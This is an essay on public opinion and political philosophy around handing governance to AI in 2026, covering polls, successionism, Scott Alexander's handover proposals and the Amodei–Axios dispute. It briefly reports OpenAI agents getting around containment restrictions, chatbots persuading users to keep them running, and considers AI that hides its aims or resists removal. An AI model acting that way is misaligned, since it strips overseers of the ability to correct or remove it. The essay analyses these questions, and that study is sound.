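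In a poll in the autumn of 2026, however, majorities rejected several futures that AI companies tend to describe as success. Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm, surveyed just over 2,000 adults. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reported on 28 November that 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and that 65 per cent rejected a world without work while 20 per cent welcomed it. According to *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026), two-thirds rejected a life like that of well-cared-for "pet dogs", blissful and free of material worries but with little role or control. About six in ten also rejected a benevolent superintelligence that would prevent harm.

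Butler used almost the same image in his 1863 letter. Few people like to think of themselves as dogs, so some may have rejected the comparison rather than the life it described. A pollster who described the same arrangement as Banks does in his Culture novels would probably get more favourable answers. Neither description is neutral, because one emphasises what people lose and the other what they enjoy.

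*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, criticised an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, because the survey's last slide gave the aim as finding out which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats". That doesn't make Blue Rose's later figures wrong, but it is a reason to look for similar results elsewhere. Blue Rose found that 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI. The Lion's *Poll* (2026) reports a similar result from a June 2026 Noble Predictive Insights poll of 2,585 people, in which 77 per cent of registered voters wanted AI always to be a tool under human control and 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights.

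People's answers about slowing AI down depend a lot on the choices they are given. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* report the results of three pollsters who asked Americans about this during the same eight days in September 2026. Blue Rose asked a more drastic version of the question.

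| Poll | Sample and date | Question, as reported | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First (The Blaze) | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS/YouGov (CBS News) | 2,051 adults, 16–18 September | What should happen to AI development? | Most want it slower; very few want it stopped |
| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | 1,277 adults, four days to 20 September | Would slowing down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
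| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | Same | Is it more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of other countries? | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
| Blue Rose (Teslo) | Just over 2,000 adults, published 28 November | Would you push a button to stop AI from advancing? | 58% yes |

Very few people in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI completely, but most people in the Blue Rose poll would press a button to stop it from advancing. These results can be consistent, because the button question had no option for people who want AI to advance more slowly, and stopping further advances would still leave them the AI they already use. The Reuters question about staying ahead made people choose between safety and competition. CBS didn't force that choice, and found that most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly and also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Both can happen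 only if China slows down too.

People also judge AI's effect on themselves differently from its effect on society. In the October poll, 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50 per cent called it good for them personally. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of respondents worldwide said in 2025 that AI products offered more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 per cent a year before. Someone can use AI happily every day while opposing the society that would result if everyone used it for everything. Most people could therefore object to such a society and still let it happen, because each person's decision to use AI is sensible and hardly affects total use.

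Some poll answers change less when the question is reworded. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, had YouGov ask 1,118 Americans about AI. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The survey gave five versions of the argument that America should build it before China, and a majority rejected each one. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) again found support for oversight across different wordings, although voters preferred compulsory safeguards to a ban. The institute has an interest in these results, but polls by news organisations also find that most Americans want more control over AI.

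It is less clear how strongly people feel. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, which surveyed 1,004 registered voters in early March 2026, 52 per cent were extremely or very concerned about AI eventually taking control of humans and 47 per cent were not. None of these surveys asked what people would give up to prevent it, and people who say humans should make all major decisions may still vote on other issues, such as lower taxes.

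### Restraint and competition in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that it was time to pace AI. OpenAI paused part of its training in August and again in September, after its agents had got around restrictions meant to contain them. Also in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence.

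State legislatures acted too. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #170* that Illinois passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026 that also requires outside audits. That month, the White House indefinitely postponed an executive order on AI. President Trump later rejected Sanders's ban because he wanted America to lead the race. In September, he said that technology companies had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

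Competition makes each of these steps hard to sustain. If one company pauses alone for three months, its customers may move to a rival, and AI research overall may hardly slow down. Every company could prefer a general pause and still continue because it expects the others to continue. Amodei's own company is an example. When he published his essay, METR was investigating how much faster Anthropic's research had become.

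These measures also apply mainly to the companies that build the most powerful models. They could make a takeover less likely, or at least delay it. But gradual disempowerment happens largely among their customers, and a bank or ministry can replace its staff with AI without breaking any of the three state laws. A pause in training would not stop this either, because organisations would go on adopting existing models for years.

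Coordination can nevertheless improve suddenly, and silence is poor evidence that people agree. Consider an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites. Suppose all 100 employees of an AI company privately think it should slow down. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. All 100 end up speaking. But if the second employee waits for two others instead of one, only the first speaks, although opinion among the staff is almost the same.

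Mowshowitz thinks something like this began in the autumn of 2026. In *AI #189* he describes a "preference cascade" in which insiders' warnings encouraged others to come forward. He cites another resignation and a day of testimony in New York City in early October. He also reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees, and that opponents were making personal attacks on people connected with AI safety to make the issue partisan. Jedlička's paper, published two months earlier, predicted both mobilisation and a reaction against it, but not which would prevail.

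### Why a belief in replacement may spread

People might also stop resisting because they come to believe in successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity as the ruler of the Earth, even at the cost of human interests. Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks this view is false and dangerous. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he focuses on why it might spread and mostly sets aside whether it is true.

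Kulveit starts from a theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Contradictory beliefs also cause errors, which people feel as discomfort, or cognitive dissonance. An idea that removes this discomfort has an advantage over competing ideas even if it is false. Such ideas can arise without anyone designing them, because people combine old ideas, repeat the combinations that appeal to them and forget the rest.

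People who build AI have a good deal of discomfort to resolve. They know the arguments that powerful AI could end in disaster, yet they are helping to make it more powerful and want to think of themselves as good people. They may grieve that machines will surpass them at what they do best, dread extinction, and want to be on the winning side. They have also learned from the last few centuries that technical progress usually improves life. They would be most comfortable believing that their work makes them heroes, that history is on their side, and that the future will be good.

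Successionism can meet all three requirements with ideas that already exist. If people are cruel and irrational, losing them seems less tragic. If preferring humans to machines is a prejudice like racism, handing over the world looks like moral progress. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and children normally inherit from their parents. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil have argued that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. If they are right, people who join in bear much less responsibility for the outcome.

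AI systems can also spread these ideas. Kulveit observes that chatbot characters that claim to be conscious or form close bonds with users can persuade people to keep them going, so they multiply where nobody moderates them. Companies have the opposite incentive and train their products to seem harmless and content. He expects this to produce a milder message about partnership between humans and AI rather than open calls to replace humans.

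Kulveit's account is plausible but hard to test, and he supports it with quotations rather than measurements. A survey could check one of its predictions, that the tension should be greatest among people who work closest to advanced AI. The account also explains too much, because someone who believes that AI will destroy the world, and that he is among the few trying to prevent it, is also a hero of his own story. Showing that a belief is comforting therefore cannot refute it, and Kulveit keeps his arguments against successionism in a separate appendix. One of them is that people may someday choose a handover wisely, but that this would not justify one that happens because nobody prevented it.

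Successionism is also only one way to remove the discomfort. According to Kulveit, more people tell themselves that it is better if the good side builds AI first, or that the risk is low. Amodei has publicly called turning over governance to AI "a bad idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Teslo describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable and thinks people should be angry with him. Lin said that he lived in a bubble and would not meet the people affected, but he didn't claim that this would be good for them.

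Judging by the polls, successionism would struggle to win over the public, but it may not need wide support to have an effect. A few thousand people build the most advanced systems, and a belief that spread only among them could still affect everyone else. The milder belief that replacement is inevitable could spread much further, since people can hold it without liking it. That belief could help make itself true, because a legislator who is sure that every other country will hand its decisions to AI has little reason to vote for holding back.

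## Whether aligned AI should be given the power to govern

A legislator might also vote to hand over power because she believes that AI would use it better than she and her colleagues do. Suppose she is right, and the system governs competently and in people's interest rather than its own or its owners'. Most of the usual fears about AI rule would then be groundless, yet many people would still refuse it. They disagree with defenders of AI rule partly over facts and partly over what government is for.

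### Government as a service

The blogger Scott Alexander defends handover in "Against Against Handover" (October 2026). He complains that critics confuse two views. Successionists want AI to rule even if it kills people or overrides their interests, and Alexander says preventing this is the whole point of AI safety. "Handoverists" put human interests first, but think aligned AI in positions of control might serve those interests well. Alexander finds this view plausible.

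He suspects that handover sounds wrong to people who share the nationalist view of the state as the highest expression of a people's life, with one of their own at the top. Liberals, he says, see the state as a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution. He argues that we would let robots collect rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the president, who is also a public servant.

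Rubbish collection is an easy case, because everyone wants the bins emptied and can see whether it has happened. Voters disagree about whether a motorway is worth the wood it would destroy, and those who lose the vote still have to pay for the road. An AI legislature would have to decide whose wishes to override, and it could not do that by competence alone. Alexander can reply that human legislators also make such decisions, often badly.

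The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a more careful version of the service view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement, as a climber does by obeying a mountain guide. But he made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Few people, for example, would let even a very reliable adviser choose their spouse. Much of the disagreement over handing power to AI is about whether government falls under this exception.

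### An AI army, an AI president and AI delegates

Alexander ranks five forms of handover from weakest to strongest, and the weakest three concern the army, the presidency and the legislature. He argues for the first on the grounds that workers and soldiers who believe in democracy lose their leverage once machines replace them, so whoever commands the military AI can seize power. A president who commands it can stage a coup. If every order also needs the approval of the speaker of the House and the military chiefs, those few people can share power among themselves. A majority of voters could approve each order with private cryptographic keys, but Alexander doubts that any country would set this up. He therefore proposes AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself and to no person or group.

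Opponents of handover still have to say who would command such an army, and some of them take the danger as seriously as Alexander does. In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), Dean Ball, a prominent opponent and OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls concentration of power the most serious category of long-term risk from AI.

Alexander adds that a would-be dictator has to win only once, so the risk of a coup accumulates over time. A 1 per cent chance of a successful coup each year comes to about 10 per cent over a decade and 63 per cent over a century. If AI soldiers instead carried a single risk of 10 per cent, because their developers may have got their values wrong at the start, they would be the safer choice over any period longer than about eleven years. But if the army replaces its models every year, and each replacement adds a new 1 per cent risk, the AI soldiers start out more dangerous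 and remain so.

Alexander calls this proposal "Kemalist AI", after Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic and whose army long regarded itself as the republic's guardian. The model is awkward because the officers who overthrew Turkey's elected governments in 1960 and 1980 claimed to be saving the republic. After the first coup, the new regime hanged the former prime minister, Adnan Menderes. An AI army loyal to democracy would likewise have to judge when democracy needed saving. If a president postponed an election during an epidemic, the soldiers would have to decide whether this was lawful caution or the beginning of a dictatorship, and nobody could overrule them.

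Somebody would also have to choose the AI soldiers' beliefs. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) describes how Anthropic refused to sign a contract with the US Department of Defense unless the department promised not to use Anthropic's technology for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain threat, and Anthropic sued. Emil Michael, an under-secretary of defense, complained that the company wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". An AI soldier that refuses orders on principle would give the Pentagon the same problem permanently. Reason, a libertarian magazine, suggests training AI to be more libertarian, but many Americans would not accept that as a neutral reading of their constitution.

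Alexander's second proposal is an AI president. He imagines that a constitutional amendment lets a future version of Anthropic's Claude run in 2028 against J. D. Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. This Claude cannot lie, has no wants of its own, consults people wiser than itself, and is closer to the reader on policy than any rival. Alexander asks readers to accept this description instead of looking for a hidden flaw, and to say whether they would vote for it. He thinks better politicians would have saved many lives, and that fifty more years of decline in American politics would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some kind of annihilation.

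An elected AI would have formal authority, but voters could remove it at the next election, and an army loyal to democracy would make sure it left. In that respect, electing an AI would be a milder handover than giving AI control of the army, although it sounds more dramatic. But voters would need to know that the AI is as described. In the same passage, Alexander worries that human politicians could win elections with AI-optimised propaganda. A bad AI candidate could win the same way.

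In the third proposal, everybody has an AI delegate. You could train yours by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a political commentator and the few points on which you disagree. It would vote as you would if you were smarter, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's delegates. You could overrule it on any issue. Alexander hopes this would avoid both corrupt representatives and overworked voters. He says interest groups in California, where citizens vote directly on some laws, try tricks such as an End Homelessness Act that spends one cent on homelessness and $10 billion on the groups themselves.

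A person's right to overrule her AI delegate helps only when she notices a vote she dislikes. If the delegate casts 5,000 votes a year and she checks 20, she has seen 0.4 per cent of them. If one company's model runs most of the delegates, a slight bias in that model could also move millions of votes in the same direction. Still, personal AI delegates would preserve political disagreement, since a socialist's delegate and a conservative's would continue to oppose each other.

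It also assumes that there is a fact about what a person would want if she were wiser. Jack Despain Zhou, who blogs as Tracing Woodgrains, denies this in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026). He thinks that every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills that compete for control. If a man wants to drink and also wants to stop, a delegate that votes on alcohol taxes as his wiser self would vote has to side with one desire against the other. Zhou concludes that perfect alignment is impossible, that a permanent peace would create permanent losers, and that the losers would be right to reject it.

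Zhou mainly objects to a passage in which, by his account, Alexander says that all we should do with a godlike and benevolent superintelligence is ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit. The objection is strong against a single, permanent ruler but weaker against an elected AI or a parliament of delegates. Every government rules people who want incompatible things, and democracy makes this bearable largely because those who lose one vote may win the next.

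### Knowing better and having the right to rule

David Estlund, a political philosopher at Brown University, accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know better than others how to govern, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. A doctor may know that you need an operation, but she still needs your consent to perform it. Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being entitled to give orders the "expert/boss fallacy".

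He thinks that authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Proposals to give experts more power tend to fail this test. Suppose a country gives graduates extra votes. Graduates may be richer and whiter, on average, than other voters. Even if the law corrects for wealth and race, somebody could reasonably suspect graduates of sharing a bias that nobody has thought to measure. People could have the same suspicion of an AI whose training reflects the choices of a few hundred employees of one company.

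Defenders of handover have two good answers to Estlund. First, an AI that wins an election does not claim power by expertise alone, because voters have given it the job. Second, Estlund accepts that people sometimes come under an authority they have not chosen. In his example, a flight attendant takes charge after a crash and orders an able passenger to help the injured. The passenger would be wrong to refuse, so she has authority over him whether he agrees or not. If AI alone could stop a pandemic or a nuclear war, it might acquire authority in the same way. But that authority would last only as long as the emergency, just as the attendant's ends once the ambulances arrive.

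Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued along similar lines on 25 November 2026 in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced in full. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it decides better and faster than democracy. He doubted the claim, but said that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He wrote that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

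Some objections to autocracy apply less clearly to rule by an aligned AI. People distrust autocrats because they steal, favour their relatives and jail their critics, and an AI that acted in people's interest would do none of this. People also resent being ruled by another person, but under an impartial AI no citizen would rank above any other, except perhaps the engineers who train it. A third objection is that an autocrat's subjects didn't choose him and can't dismiss him. This counts heavily against an AI that takes power uninvited or that nobody can remove, but much less against one elected to a four-year term.

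Even voters who had chosen an AI might not understand what it did with its power. John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, raised this problem in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). By algocracy he means a system of government that algorithms organise and constrain. Danaher thinks public decisions are legitimate only if they have good results and people can take part in them and understand them. Algorithms can make these requirements conflict, because the system with the best results may be the one whose reasoning is hardest to follow. A parole system might release fewer dangerous prisoners than any board of human judges but give a prisoner no reasons he could dispute.

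Danaher considers several solutions. People could insist on human review, improve their own reasoning, use technology to watch the powerful, or each work with their own algorithm, much as Alexander's voters would. He doubts that any would be enough. Human reviewers, for example, are of little use if the algorithm is valuable because it finds patterns that they cannot.

Citizens don't understand much of what human governments do, either. Few people could explain how their central bank forecasts inflation, and no minister has time to go through a budget with every taxpayer. A governing AI could go through it with each of them in plain language, for as long as they liked. But it would meet Danaher's requirement only if it gave its actual reasons, and a system that is good at explaining may also be good at finding reasons that people will accept, even if they aren't its own.

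### Ball's defence of human primacy

Ball objects to handover on other grounds. He wrote OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, and says its views are his own, not the company's. The title refers to an institutional vision in which human primacy ends. He finds this vision common in the technology industry, though people usually whisper or imply it.

Ball describes a company whose AI does almost everything better than people can, even people with AI to help them. Competition then pushes the company's human managers aside, much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. Once this has happened throughout the economy, markets may serve machines at least as much as people. Ball doesn't claim to know what would follow, but people might benefit enormously if the machines held them in high regard.

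Ball resists even that outcome because he thinks humanity's history of building society and civilisation justifies its continued control of them, according to *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, The Harvard Salient's hostile account of his lecture on 22 October 2026. In this account, he says AI systems may join the conversation but must recognise that it is a "human conversation". He calls this attitude "human chauvinism".

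Building something gives people only a weak claim to control it forever. Founders lose control of their companies, and almost everyone alive inherited civilisation rather than building it. Ball's argument is more persuasive if it rests on whose lives are at stake. The residents of a town may run it themselves, even if a management company would do it better, because they live there. But the argument then depends again on the value of self-government, and the history of civilisation is largely irrelevant to it.

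The Harvard Salient objects that Ball values human activity just because it is human and has no account of what makes a human life good. It also reports that his remedies include stricter rules on data, clearer limits on what AI systems may do, restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. He prefers agreements and incentives to direct regulation because he fears regulation would drive development underground, as the war on drugs did with narcotics. But giving a trusted few exclusive access to powerful AI would come close to the concentration of power he warns against in *These Parchment Barriers*, and it might benefit OpenAI, which could expect to be among the few.

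### The dispute of November 2026

Amodei wrote his post in reply to a 25 November Axios report about his company, Anthropic. Axios reported that executives at rival firms were pushing back against the view, which it called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI. According to a summary in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, unnamed sources familiar with internal discussions told Axios of a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this, saying that Amodei had consistently argued for human control and that Claude's training teaches it not to undermine human oversight.

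Someone can believe that AI will govern without believing that it should, and may even dread the prospect. Ball, who spoke to Axios under his own name, made this distinction. He called handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" and added that only some of the people who hold it think it would be good.

Amodei called the report absurd. He pointed to essays in which he recommends using AI to help citizens, who would still make the decisions. He also pointed to his warnings about AI companies usurping power, which he says apply even to a company that would hand that power to an AI. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, found the denial consistent with everything else he knew Amodei had said publicly.

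Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and cites more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. A 2023 company slide made public in a lawsuit includes the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase appears in brackets in a question about the company's vision for the next 5, 10 or 15 years, and may have been a joke or a serious hope. Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who opposes handover, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. An estimate about such a loosely defined community is weak evidence of what any company's chief executive believes.

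Amodei also accused his critics of confusing AI that runs the world with AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes software from start to finish. He rejects the first, but his view of the second is mixed, and he would limit some of it. Anthropic said in early November that it did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Amodei also thinks it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt, and that people will want to keep some activities for themselves even if AI does them better.

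The distinction works well for formal authority, since designing a drug doesn't give anyone the right to make laws. It is less reliable for effective control, which people can lose without giving AI permission to govern, as they do in Ball's imaginary company. Opponents of handover who want to keep AI from gaining either formal authority or effective control also need limits on some tasks, including Amodei's own example of AI building AI.

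His rivals' statements were short. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier in November, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that we should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that people will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. NDTV Profit read this as a warning. Zhou, however, cites another Musk post, about humanity as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence, as evidence that he would welcome such a future.

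All these companies sell, or hope to sell, systems that take over human work, and none of the statements included a commitment to sell fewer of them. Anthropic's shares had been trading for six days when Axios published its report, so the company had an obvious reason to reject a view that most Americans dislike. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic and gain if customers and politicians distrust it. According to Yeni Şafak, their executives also worried privately that talk of ceding control would increase the political backlash against AI. Musk's company SpaceXAI builds AI models, and his company Neuralink develops the brain implants that he thinks could help people keep up with AI. *Man Building Superintelligence Warns Humanity About Superintelligence* (2026), a satirical blog post, criticizes Wang in its title for building the technology he warns about.

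Amodei himself made this charge against his competitors, saying that some chief executives repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. He cited Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons as proof that his company was different. The refusal was costly, which makes it better evidence than a slogan. But it concerned how people use AI, and it doesn't show what Anthropic would do with a system it considered fit to govern. Amodei told CBS in September that a combination of elected governments might share oversight of the technology, and that arranging this would take years.

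### The missing alternative

Zvi Mowshowitz does not want a handover either, but he thinks most of its opponents have no workable plan for avoiding one. Every alternative he has seen for a world with superintelligence either involves something worse or is too unstable to last long. The only other option he knows of is not to build superintelligence. In his view, most AI companies understand that people do not want a handover, have nothing better to offer, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the rest.

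The most developed proposal Mowshowitz discusses comes from Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI. Barak wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use their lead to keep those systems from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Barak admits that the plan will fail on the current path. Mowshowitz replies that it would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak has no good way to set or enforce one.

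Others offer less complete answers. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, rejects the silent consensus. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants governments to require companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated. These reports would help a government notice a handover in progress, but the government would still have to decide how to respond. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that stopping might be hard because, for decades, the organisations that devoted themselves most to the coming machine world have been the most successful.

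*Four visions of Transformative AI success* supports Mowshowitz on one point. It considers a future in which people stay in charge and use AI only as a helper, and is strongly pessimistic that they could defend themselves against an autonomous AI that ruthlessly sought power, whether somebody built it by accident or on purpose. Unlike such an AI, the helpers would have to wait for human decisions. Governments could try to prevent anyone from building one, but they would have to succeed everywhere.

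An agreement not to build superintelligence has the same problem, since one country breaking it may be enough to ruin it. An unstable arrangement can still be worth having if it lasts long enough for people to find a better one. Even if handing power to superintelligence were the only way to survive, that would show only that people need to do it. As with Estlund's flight attendant, this argument supports powers that end with the emergency, but a handover to superintelligence might never end.

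### Whether anyone could verify alignment

The case for handover assumes that the AI is aligned, and a real government would need evidence of this before handing over power. Ball doubts that anyone can supply it. In September 2026 he wrote that human experts have lost, or will soon lose, the ability to guarantee that the most advanced systems will not do dangerous and unpredictable things, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). He thinks it is almost true by definition that people cannot predict what something more intelligent than themselves will do.

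A beginner can't predict a chess champion's next move but can safely predict that the champion will win, because she knows what he is trying to do. To trust a governing AI, people would need the same kind of knowledge about its goals, and they can't get it from good behaviour alone. If a system makes 3,000 test decisions without a disaster, its true disaster rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, at 95 per cent confidence. Even that limit holds only if later decisions resemble the tests, and a system that hid its aims could behave differently once nobody could remove it.

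Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* lists the conditions that must hold before people let AI develop its successors, manage risks and make strategic decisions. The systems must not be scheming against us, and they must be aligned and effective enough at these tasks. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. Weaker systems are presumably easier to check. But a system just good enough for safety research might be unfit to run a country, so this advice is of little use for Alexander's AI president.

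Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. A finance minister who sets the budget using AI forecasts that nobody can check has handed over trust but still makes the decisions. A city that lets software run its traffic lights and audits the results every month has handed over decisions without much trust. Voters might safely allow the second arrangement in many areas long before anyone can verify an AI's deepest goals.

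### Whether people could revoke a handover

If a handover could be revoked, its supporters would not have to be certain that the AI was aligned. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned, and people would succeed in removing it in four cases out of five. The risk of permanent misrule then falls to 2 per cent. But a misaligned AI would probably resist removal, so that success rate is likely too optimistic.

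Deskilling also affects the people who review a good AI's work. A contribution to *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that organisations tend to hand over the most demanding decisions first, which are the ones that taught people judgement. Reviewers can still sound competent long afterwards, and if the AI performs well, nothing forces them to find out what skills they have lost. An AI government might therefore become harder to replace the longer it succeeds.

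An AI that served people well could try to prevent this. If its citizens wanted to be able to change their minds, it could leave some departments to people, train human officials, and hold a vote every few years on whether it should keep governing. If it refused, that would suggest it was less aligned than it seemed. But Alexander's first proposal would make it harder to take power back from the AI. A would-be dictator could try to capture any switch that lets voters disarm the AI soldiers, and the president in *Colossus* gave up control of his missiles for a similar reason. A country may be unable to keep the power to recall its army without also risking the army's misuse.

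A vote for a permanent handover would also bind people who never took part in it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom does not allow a person to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. The case against an irrevocable vote is in one way stronger than Mill's, because the voters would give away other people's future as well as their own.

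### What self-government is worth apart from its results

Two countries could have identical laws, incomes and public services even if citizens chose the laws in the first and an AI chose them in the second, correctly but without asking. Anyone who thinks the first country is in some way better off values self-government independently of its results.

Few people who value self-government would accept unlimited harm to keep it. If an AI government could prevent 50,000 of the half a million deaths in a country each year, a voter who still refused it would have to explain that choice to the families of those who died. Amodei says that people should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security, which seems to commit him to refusing however many lives the AI could save. Most democracies make smaller trades, such as letting judges overrule elected politicians, but they keep ways of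 changing the arrangement.

Kwame Nkrumah's movement for the independence of the Gold Coast, now Ghana, said in its motto that it preferred "self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". Many colonised peoples made the same choice, which suggests that people really have this preference. But colonial rulers rarely governed in their subjects' interest, so their subjects had other good reasons to throw them out. No country has had to decide whether to dismiss a foreign ruler who was better in every other respect.

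In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued that under a despot who managed everything well, people's minds and their concern for one another would shrink from lack of use. This is still an argument from results, since it depends on what passivity does to people. A good AI could perhaps avoid the harm by leaving schools, parks and local courts to residents. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would object that the residents ran these things only with the AI's permission.

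People who judge a government only by its results also have to decide whose interests count. An essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues for handing power to philosophically reflective AIs because they are more likely to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit moral catastrophes. To the objection that this would disenfranchise people, the essay responds that the default path could disenfranchise a far larger number of digital minds, and that one promising way to hand over power is to give AIs basic political rights. A voter who accepted Alexander's case because the AI would serve people has no reason yet to accept this one, since a government that gave equal weight to the interests of billions of digital minds might often decide against her.
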